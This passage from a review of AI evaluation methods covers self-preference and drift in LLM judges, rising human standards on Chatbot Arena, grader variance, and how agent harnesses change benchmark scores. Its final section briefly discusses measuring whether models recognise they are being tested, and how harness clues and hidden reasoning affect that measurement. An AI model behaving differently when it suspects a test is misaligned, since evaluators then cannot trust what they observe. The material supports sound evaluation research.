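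The new judge is stricter, and by its standard the improvement is 8 points, not 2. If the old judge is still available and scores the new replies at 74, the new model leads by 4 points under the old judge and 8 under the new one. Both judges' scores then show an improvement, but of different sizes, and someone has to read the replies on which the judges differ.

Arena made such a switch on its live leaderboard on 12 October 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the company replaced a set of rules for detecting agents' failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed hidden errors. Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time and renamed the score from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability". The new name discourages readers from comparing scores across that date, but a proper comparison would require regrading the old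 logs.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the underlying problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A score may move because the new judge is more accurate, has different biases, does worse on some kinds of item, or writes verdicts that the software reads differently. They tested eight judges that differed in size or release date, and the larger or newer judge was not always better. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on one set of comparisons from 46% to 62%, but on another set the largest Qwen3 judge was no better than the smallest (77% and 78%). Four successive releases of MiniMax's model showed no reliable improvement.

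Differences between conditions sometimes persist when the judge changes. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated one part or another of harmful requests into Spanish. The choice of part changed the refusal rate of one model, Mistral Small 4, by 13.7 points under one judge and 12.1 under another. Comparing conditions within one model is easier than comparing models, because a judge probably makes similar errors on the model's replies under both conditions.

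Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested such comparisons with data from Chatbot Arena, a website on which visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They had five AI judges decide 4,000 of these contests between nine models, showing each pair of answers in both orders and hiding the models' names. They had predicted that the rankings would mostly survive a change of judge, and registered a threshold for this in advance. The prediction failed:

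| Judge | Pairs of models ranked differently from voters (of 36) | Favours Anthropic's models | Favours Google's | Favours OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

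(The last three columns show, in points, how much more often each judge sided with a company's models than the voters did.)

A judge that ranked the models at random would disagree with the voters on the order of about 18 pairs, so GPT-6 Luna barely beat chance. But it ran with reasoning off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, so the choice of judge is confounded with the reasoning setting. The voters' preferences also don't establish which answers are correct. Opus and Sonnet may have disagreed with the voters because they gave more weight to accuracy than to presentation, but Han and Kim could not test this.

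### Judges that favour their own family

The same table shows how hard it is to tell whether judges favour models from their own company. Gemini Flash-Lite sided with Google's models 15.5 points more often than voters did, but Anthropic's Haiku favoured them almost as much, and the judge that most favoured Anthropic's models came from OpenAI. Voters had ranked a Google model first and three Anthropic models last, and single votes are noisy. A judge that had the same preferences as voters but applied them more consistently would produce wider gaps in the same direction, which may explain the figures for both Gemini Flash-Lite and Haiku.

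Evidence that AI judges prefer their own text goes back at least to 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own writing from others'. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew correspondingly. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do.

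Many measurements of this bias are themselves confounded, because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Judges also make mistakes on hard questions for reasons other than this bias. For cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore uses as its baseline how often the judge would pick an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

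Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, solved the problem with a crossed design. Judges from four families of open models each compared answers from all four families, for 9,312 judgments in total. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The better one compares different judges' support for the same family, so the quality of the answers cancels out:

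| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for it | Obvious measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

(Support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

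The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased, although the obvious measure makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi look fair. Yi's bias was hidden because its answers were the weakest. The average bias was 6.7 points, but it fell to 3.7 when Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge, so the size depends heavily on the panel. The models are also old and fairly small. Still, the bias affected decisions. When one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the competing models, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

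Hiding the models' names helps with part of this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, so there was little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. They scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

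Judges can recognise the source of a written answer without a label. In Pombal, Rei and Martins's *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs much more when they correctly identified them. On a coding test, the bias ratio, which would be 1 without bias, reached 1.88 for the recognised outputs. Familiarity may also cause bias without recognition. In Awuni's experiment, judges found each word of their own family's answers about twice as probable as each word of other families', and statistically adjusting for this removed 61% of the same-family effect. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since judges may find good answers more predictable. Pombal and colleagues also found a ratio of 1.48 among the most predictable coding answers, so familiarity is unlikely to fully explain the bias.

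### Rising human standards on Chatbot Arena

Human graders change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either of two answers, call a tie or call both bad, and saw the models' names only after voting. The study used only models that should not change, either open models with published weights or dated versions that companies offer as fixed.

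The analysis compares each pair of models only with itself at other times, so a change in which models people saw cannot produce a trend. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters kept choosing the stronger model at about the same rate. In 2024, when they cast 92% of the votes, it won 66.5% of the contests that had a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a 95% interval of ±1.9 points for the total change. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, but those months had few votes and a small set of early models.

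Harder questions, altered services or a redesigned page could also have produced more rejections, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in many ways:

| Comparison of the same pair of models over time | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy questions in English, without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
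| Only within periods between changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, over at least a month | 2.30 |
| First-time voters, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within individual voters matters most because it rules out a changing crowd as the whole explanation. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, so something besides voting on the site raised standards. Seeing a strong model in the previous contest did not make the next vote harsher. This fits a standard that rises slowly as people get used to better AI.

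The log has two remaining weaknesses. It identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in a home or office. It also contains no text, only labels for language, subject and difficulty, so it would miss a shift to harder questions within the same label, which may happen as people learn what AI can do. Questions that many visitors repeated would be a good check, but the estimate of their trend is imprecise (1.61 points, with a standard error of 0.96). Rising standards are the most likely main cause, but how much they contribute is uncertain.

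The number of votes also makes the study look more precise than it is. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.07 if the analysis allows only for correlation between votes on the same pair. Votes in the same week were also correlated, and allowing for that raises the standard error to 0.18.

Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that AI had not improved. At 1.71 points a month, a model tested in December would lose about 15 points relative to one tested in March.

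### Correcting the drift with frozen references

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tried to remove the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated how harsh each month's votes were, using only pairs that did not include that model. They subtracted these month effects from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

Before the correction, the average trend was 1.40 points a month and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average to 0.19, but this is weak evidence that the drift was shared, because the models also served as references for one another. If half of them had drifted by 3 points and the others not at all, subtracting the average of the rest would still have brought the overall average close to zero. The individual trends are stronger evidence. Only four of the 18 models still had a significant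 trend after the correction, three upward and one downward, so most of the drift was shared.

Like the reference models in the previous section, the correction works only if the drift affects every model equally and the references stay the same. It also assumes that people asked the references similar questions. The four remaining trends show that these assumptions can fail for a particular model. A saved set of questions and answers would be a stricter reference, because neither could change.

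A tester may not want to remove all of the drift. A provider deciding whether an update broke something needs the corrected figure, which shows how acceptable a model would have been by the standards of the starting month. The raw figure shows whether the model satisfies people now, and a provider deciding whether to replace an old model may care more about that.

### Why intervals get worse as items are added

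Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the grader contributes to the error in an average score. His framework, total evaluation error, extends the variance decomposition from the second section to judges, the wording of instructions and repeated runs. He applied it to a sample from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry group MLCommons, which funded his work. Three AI judges assessed 141 replies from four models:

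| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wording that affects the judges differently | 12.4% |
| General effect of wording | under 0.5% |

The replies were fixed, so "wording" here means the instructions to the judge. The small share doesn't contradict the large effects that prompt format can have on the model under test.

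Leaving out the smaller terms for wording, the error of the average score for *N* items, *J* judges and *R* gradings of each item by each judge is:

variance = item variance / *N* + judge variance / *J* + item-by-judge variance / (*N* × *J*) + noise / (*N* × *J* × *R*)

Adding items shrinks every term except judge variance / *J*. The ordinary confidence interval leaves that term out, because a tester with one judge sees only how the scores vary between items. More items therefore make the interval narrower around that judge's average, which may be far from the average of other suitable judges. The next table shows this for a model that scores about 70%, if judges' averages differ with a standard deviation of 2 points:

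| Items, one judge | Standard error the interval assumes | Actual standard error | How often a 95% interval contains the average over all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 16% |

Messing found the same pattern in simulations based on 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests, which three judges had scored under five wordings. With one judge and one wording, the ordinary interval did reasonably well for 100 contests, but for 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. His own interval was wider than necessary for that fixed set of judges and wordings.

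For the safety sample, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgements. A full set of five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgements as the single-judge, single-wording design. On the Arena contests, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers from 1 to 5. When they chose between two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

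The exact shares are uncertain, because three judges give only a very rough idea of how much judges vary in general. Leaving out any one of them changed the combined share of the judge-related terms from 73% to between 68% and 83%. A single decision can also change the shares considerably. On the knowledge test MMLU, which needs no judge, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance across four versions of the prompt. Messing had excluded a fifth version, which lacked an instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off replies. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

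The framework also omits the interaction between the judge and the model under test, which matters more for comparisons. If one judge grades both models, its general strictness cancels out, as the effect of a shared test day does. The 43.8% is therefore very useful for deciding how far to trust a single safety score, but not much help in deciding whether one model is safer than another. For that, the tester needs to know whether the judge grades the two models differently.

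### Separating strict graders from biased ones

The UK AI Security Institute published a statistical framework for this in 2025. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), each score depends on a sum much like the one in the first section, with the grader in place of the batch:

underlying score = average + grader's strictness + model's quality + grader-by-model interaction

The program then converts the underlying score into a grade on the scale the graders used, such as 1 to 10. It estimates a range of plausible values for each term, and analysts can add terms for the test item or the length of a reply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the aim is to assess the graders and answer the original research question with the same data.

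Dubois and colleagues explain the method with simulated data. In one example, a human and an AI judge both grade two models' answers to the same 50 questions. The AI judge gives lower grades throughout, but model A still comes out ahead, so its strictness does not affect the choice of model. In the next example, a second AI judge comes from model B's family, and the interaction terms suggest that each AI judge favours the model from its own family. Some of the estimates overlap, so the fictional researcher would need more data to be sure.

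The framework can also separate bias from noise when graders disagree. In one simulation, the graders agreed about which answers were better and differed mostly in which part of the scale they used. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which suggests very inconsistent graders, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average strictness.

These simulations show what the method can detect, but they don't measure how large the biases of real judges are. The method also needs overlapping data, because judge and model are completely confounded if each judge grades only its own family's model. A human grader in the data provides a reference only to the extent that the human's grades are correct.

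### Grading designs and what they leave unsolved

Most of the protection has to come from how the tester arranges the grading:

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all outputs together, in random order, with names hidden | Changes in the grader during the work, and the effect of names | Styles that the judge recognises or prefers |
| Regrade old outputs with the new judge | The difference in strictness between the two judges | Errors that depend on the model, and the old serving conditions |
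| Use several judges from different families | Much of one judge's strictness and favouritism | Errors that the judges share |
| Ask which of two answers is better, in both orders | General strictness, and the advantage of being shown first | Favouritism, and whether either answer is acceptable |

Style is difficult to hide. A tester could have another model rewrite all the replies in one style, but this might remove the flattery that the test is meant to measure. Arena instead adjusts its rankings for style statistically, which a later section covers. A simpler precaution is to use judges from outside the families under test, but an outside judge isn't necessarily neutral, as Luna's preference for Anthropic's models shows.

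Side-by-side verdicts worked well on Chatbot Arena as standards rose, but Han and Kim's judges used them too and still produced very different rankings. Each pair of answers also needs to be judged in both orders. If a judge consistently prefers one answer and picks it with probability *p*, departing from that preference only through random slips, its verdicts in the two orders will conflict in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is never more than half. The Gemma judge in Awuni's experiment reversed itself 78.8% of the time, so it must often have followed the order instead of the content. Counting such reversals as ties prevents the order from favouring either model, but discards the information in those comparisons.

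Using several judges is less effective than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which reduces nine votes to the equivalent of:

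9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, and the panel's accuracy of 72.0% was hardly better than the best judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a tester without correct answers wouldn't know which judge was best. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

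This is compatible with Messing's finding that extra judges improve precision more than anything else. His formula measures how much judges differ from one another, which averaging reduces. An error that all the judges share causes no disagreement, so it does not appear in the formula. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a mistake. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models for which the voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22, and both were wrong about the same remaining pair. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right about seven. Accepting its conclusions only when Haiku agreed left eight, of which seven were right. A second judge can thus catch a poor judge's mistakes, but requiring the two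 to agree left most comparisons undecided.

Human labels on a sample of replies from each model can reveal such mistakes if the raters don't share them. In the example at the start of this section, 200 labelled replies from each model would be enough to estimate the judge's 9-point distortion with a 95% interval of about ±6 points. The tester should draw both samples at random and have the same people label them together, or the human grades will have a batch effect too.

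## How much of an agent's score belongs to the harness, from 2024

An agent may call its model a hundred times during one task, and the harness determines what the model sees on each call. The harness therefore has many more chances to affect the result than it does when a model answers a single question. Since 2024, developers of coding agents have reported higher scores from changing only the harness, and researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score comes from the model.

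### How a harness changes what an agent does

At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, descriptions of the tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness ends the run.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested three harnesses on software repair. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the record of a run, so the run ends when the record no longer fits in the model's input. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 runs on hard tasks ended this way. Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense the record when it grows, each lost at most one run this way. Most of the 11 runs were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

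Condensing can also go wrong. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs of a DeepSeek model in the Nanobot harness. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced the results of tool calls with a notice before the model had seen them.

A model may also request tools that the harness doesn't have. In the harness Goose, Qwen3.8-27B requested missing tools 69 times, on 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected. All but one of these requests were for a tool that reads files. Other models in Goose read the files with shell commands instead. OpenCode has a tool that reads files, and Qwen requested no missing tools there.

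Models can repair many errors if the harness reports them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs returns neither a result nor an error. In 34 runs, PI waited for a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, which protects against such waits.

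A harness's stopping rules can penalise one model's habits. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats a failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs in the tests by Li and colleagues, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had completed its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

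The tester then has to decide how to score an interrupted run. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) graded whatever code existed when a run reached its 20-minute limit, and 22 of the 81 runs that timed out had already produced a correct solution. Counting every timeout as a failure would have penalised a slow harness even when its agent had solved the task.

### Published scores from mixed harnesses

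Vendors and leaderboards often report a model's score in whatever harness the tester chose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects examples of how much the harness can change a score. On the coding test SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code. On a related test, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in a public harness and 72–75% in its developer's own harness.

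Large gaps also appeared with earlier models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of a set of coding tasks when little effort went into getting the best out of it and 62.2% when much more did.

Such figures show that published scores from different harnesses are hard to compare, but they don't isolate the cause, because different teams built the harnesses and put in different amounts of engineering work. The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can matter as much as the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who had tried only the minimal adapter would have attributed the low score to the harness, or perhaps the model.

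### Two comparisons with opposite answers

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, published in May 2026, argues that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Its experiment ran each combination of model and harness twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well agents repair real software. The minimal harness kept the whole record, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness shortened the record, offered fewer tools and retried after temporary faults. The full harness also made the agent check its work at each step and could return it to an earlier state.

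| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of a single model's scores across harnesses averages 18.5, which is 7.8 times the average variance of 2.4 between models in the same harness. In terms of standard deviation, scores spread about 2.8 times as widely across harnesses as across models.

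Both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Splitting the nine scores as in the first section gives variances of 16.7 for the harnesses, 0.6 for the models and 1.8 for interaction and noise together. Excluding the interaction would raise the ratio from 7.8 to about 30, so the result doesn't depend on counting interaction as a harness effect.

The ratio of the harness effect to the model effect would be different for other models or harnesses. The researchers picked three models because a coding leaderboard placed them within 0.8 points of one another, and built three harnesses ranging from minimal to full, so a large ratio was likely from the start. The experiment still shows that harness design can change scores by 8.5 to 13 points, more than the gap between many competing models.

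The paper also checks nine times whether two models keep their order when the harness changes, and counts six reversals. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Repeating a combination never changed its score by more than 1 point. This is surprisingly steady, because if 7% of outcomes changed between runs, two scores on 100 tasks would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. Even that much noise could hardly explain why all three models gained so much from the full harness.

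Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, came to the opposite conclusion in September. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, in two harnesses per model: Terminus-2, which is not tied to any of the models' makers, and the harness of the model's own maker. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451, which was 5.2 times the span of the harness effects (0.087).

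The eight models ranged from flagships such as Claude Opus 4.6 to the very small GPT-5-nano, so a wide spread between their scores was likely from the start. There were also only four harnesses, and eight values typically span about 1.4 times as much as four values from the same distribution. When Shi and colleagues later ran 82 especially hard tasks once per combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points in Terminus-2, but gained 8.5 points from moving to OpenAI's harness.

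Harness-Bench covers enough combinations of models and harnesses to test how much the harness's apparent share of the score depends on which ones are compared. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks and scored the finished files from 0 to 100. The next table shows the average gap between the best and worst models in each harness, and between the best and worst harnesses for each model.

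| Included in the comparison | Average gap between models | Average gap between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight strongest models, seven harnesses | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| The same without Nanobot | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Eight strongest models and Gemma-4-31B, seven harnesses | 13.6 | 6.7 |
| All ten models, seven harnesses | 20.0 | 9.9 |

Adding one weaker model doubles the gap between models, and removing one weaker harness cuts the gap between harnesses by a third. Model and harness matter equally in the first row, but the model matters twice as much as the harness in the last two. These changes can explain most of the conflict between the May and September results without an error in either.

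### A rerun as the yardstick

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, as many harness comparisons do. If a rerun flipped a tenth of the pass/fail outcomes, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would typically differ by 3 or 4 points on 274 tasks. More than half of the average gap of 6.6 points could then be noise.

Liu and Han measured this noise directly in October 2026. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of these harnesses with nothing changed. For each pair of runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median share of outcomes that differed was 13% between identical reruns, 13% between harnesses and 26% between models.

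Switching harnesses can change the same share of outcomes as a rerun and still raise the score, so equal shares don't rule out a harness effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on a quarter of the tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. A rerun then changes 12.5% of all outcomes. If a better harness raises the chance of success on the uncertain tasks to 70%, the score rises by 5 points. But outcomes in the old and new harnesses still differ on half of the uncertain tasks (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 12.5% of the total.

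The pass rates are more convincing. Liu and Han ran four of the models on 445 further tasks and compared each pair of harnesses on each model. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% confidence interval excluded a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses had the best result with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for best with the remaining model.

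One result shows how a single run can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap between those two harnesses was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A tester who had done only the second run would probably have reported a harness effect.

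The size of the test set limits how small a difference even a rerun can detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

The two findings are compatible because these harnesses were finished products, whereas the May comparison included one that deliberately lacked basic functions. Switching between good harnesses may change the score little on average, even though using a crude one loses many points. With GLM-5.3-Flash, however, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

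### Effects that depend on the model and the task

The clearest exception in Liu and Han's study is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, whose success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the same model's in the other harnesses. When a reply exceeds the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with such a reply and 33 of them failed, which is close to the size of the whole deficit. Raising the limit on 73 affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports overlong replies as the explanation for the deficit, although the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

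With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. This gap is weaker evidence of a harness effect, because it was the largest of 21 differences on that set and chance probably exaggerated it. The two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the other 445 tasks.

Starace's comparison was preregistered and gives stronger evidence that model and harness interact. It tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three harnesses. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting (ReAct), another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made a complete plan before acting. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, showed the largest gap between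 harnesses on the harder questions, solving 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. Starace had predicted the opposite, that better models would depend less on the harness. The test for interaction gave p < 0.0001.

The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out the many Opus runs that a software fault ended in the two structured harnesses. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures, and about 23 if they would have succeeded as often as the runs in ReAct. ReAct also had different tools, with another way of browsing the web and no text editor. Opus gained about equally from the two structured harnesses, which shared the same tools, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

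In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B was a poor fit for Goose, where it scored 25.9, compared with 65.1 in OpenCode. For the other nine models, the best and worst harnesses were only 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Part of Qwen's gap came from its requests for missing tools, but these affected about 13% of the inspected tasks, so they could explain at most about 13 of the 39 points. In some other Goose runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but never turned them into a plan or files.

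Li and colleagues tested two leading models in the same four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, so it could be due to chance. But the gap changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which is far too much to be chance. Some of that change may come from commands that hung in PI, but this happened in only 34 PI runs across five models and two benchmarks.

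The best harness also depended on the kind of task, changing from one benchmark to another for four of the five models in this study. The fifth, Kimi K3, scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues had assembled that agent themselves from openJiuwen's components, and on two of the benchmarks they added a message before each call giving the time remaining. Its advantage may therefore not hold for openJiuwen in general.

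### A benchmark that a script could almost win

In the published version of ComtradeBench, the harness handled nearly all of the task. An agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes totals in with them. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few blanks in a template. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script without any model scored 96.8.

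*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an audit of ComtradeBench by its own developers, found a second fault in the grader. The grader checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records with a consistent description scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

The developers then changed the harness and the grader separately. The new harness left all the decisions to the model, and the new grader compared the submitted records with the true ones. The table shows four of the seven models they tested, on one task with five repetitions:

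| Model | Harness decides, old grader | Harness decides, new grader | Model decides, old grader | Model decides, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Improving only the grader could not separate the seven models, because in the old harness they all submitted exactly the same data. Changing only the harness did separate them, but the old grader still scored them wrongly. It ranked GPT-5 below Claude Fable 5 although both had submitted perfect records, and it gave Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. With both the new harness and the better grader, average scores on five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two models.

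The new scores don't isolate the ability to handle faults either. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the harness managed the paging and the final file, but submitted nothing useful when it had to write out the whole list itself. Its score of zero therefore mostly reflects trouble delivering the data.

A benchmark can support a claim about a model only if the harness leaves the relevant decisions to the model. A harness that retries every failed request may work very well in a product, but a benchmark that uses it can't show which models would have retried on their own.

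### Clarifying questions, signs of test awareness and cheating

The comparisons so far mostly score finished work. A harness can also change the behaviours that safety evaluations count, and sometimes directly determines whether a behaviour is possible.

The harness can affect a test of whether agents ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists requests for input among the things a harness controls. If the harness has no way to pass a question to a user, a model that would otherwise ask has to guess. If it treats any message without a tool request as the end of the task, the question ends the run and may count as a failure. Suppose model A asks in 40% of ambiguous tasks and model B in 20% when the harness offers a tool for questions, but both ask in 2% without it. The harness without the tool would hide the difference between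 the two models, much as ComtradeBench's harness made the models it tested look equally capable.

Counts of how often a model's output describes the task as a test have similar problems. The harness supplies many of the clues that it is a test, such as instructions, file names and any mention of a time limit. Ordinary users seldom send the kind of countdown that Li and colleagues added to openJiuwen, so a model might treat it as a sign of a test. Noël's experiment in the first section supports this concern, since changing only the wording around a task changed how models ranked on an internal measure of test awareness.

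The harness and its settings also affect how much of a model's reasoning researchers can read. Starace switched extended reasoning off for every model, and the logs did not keep any reasoning that still occurred. A researcher who searched those logs for remarks about being tested could find few or none, even if the models had suspected a test. A fair comparison of two models needs the same clues, the same reasoning setting and equally complete logs for both.

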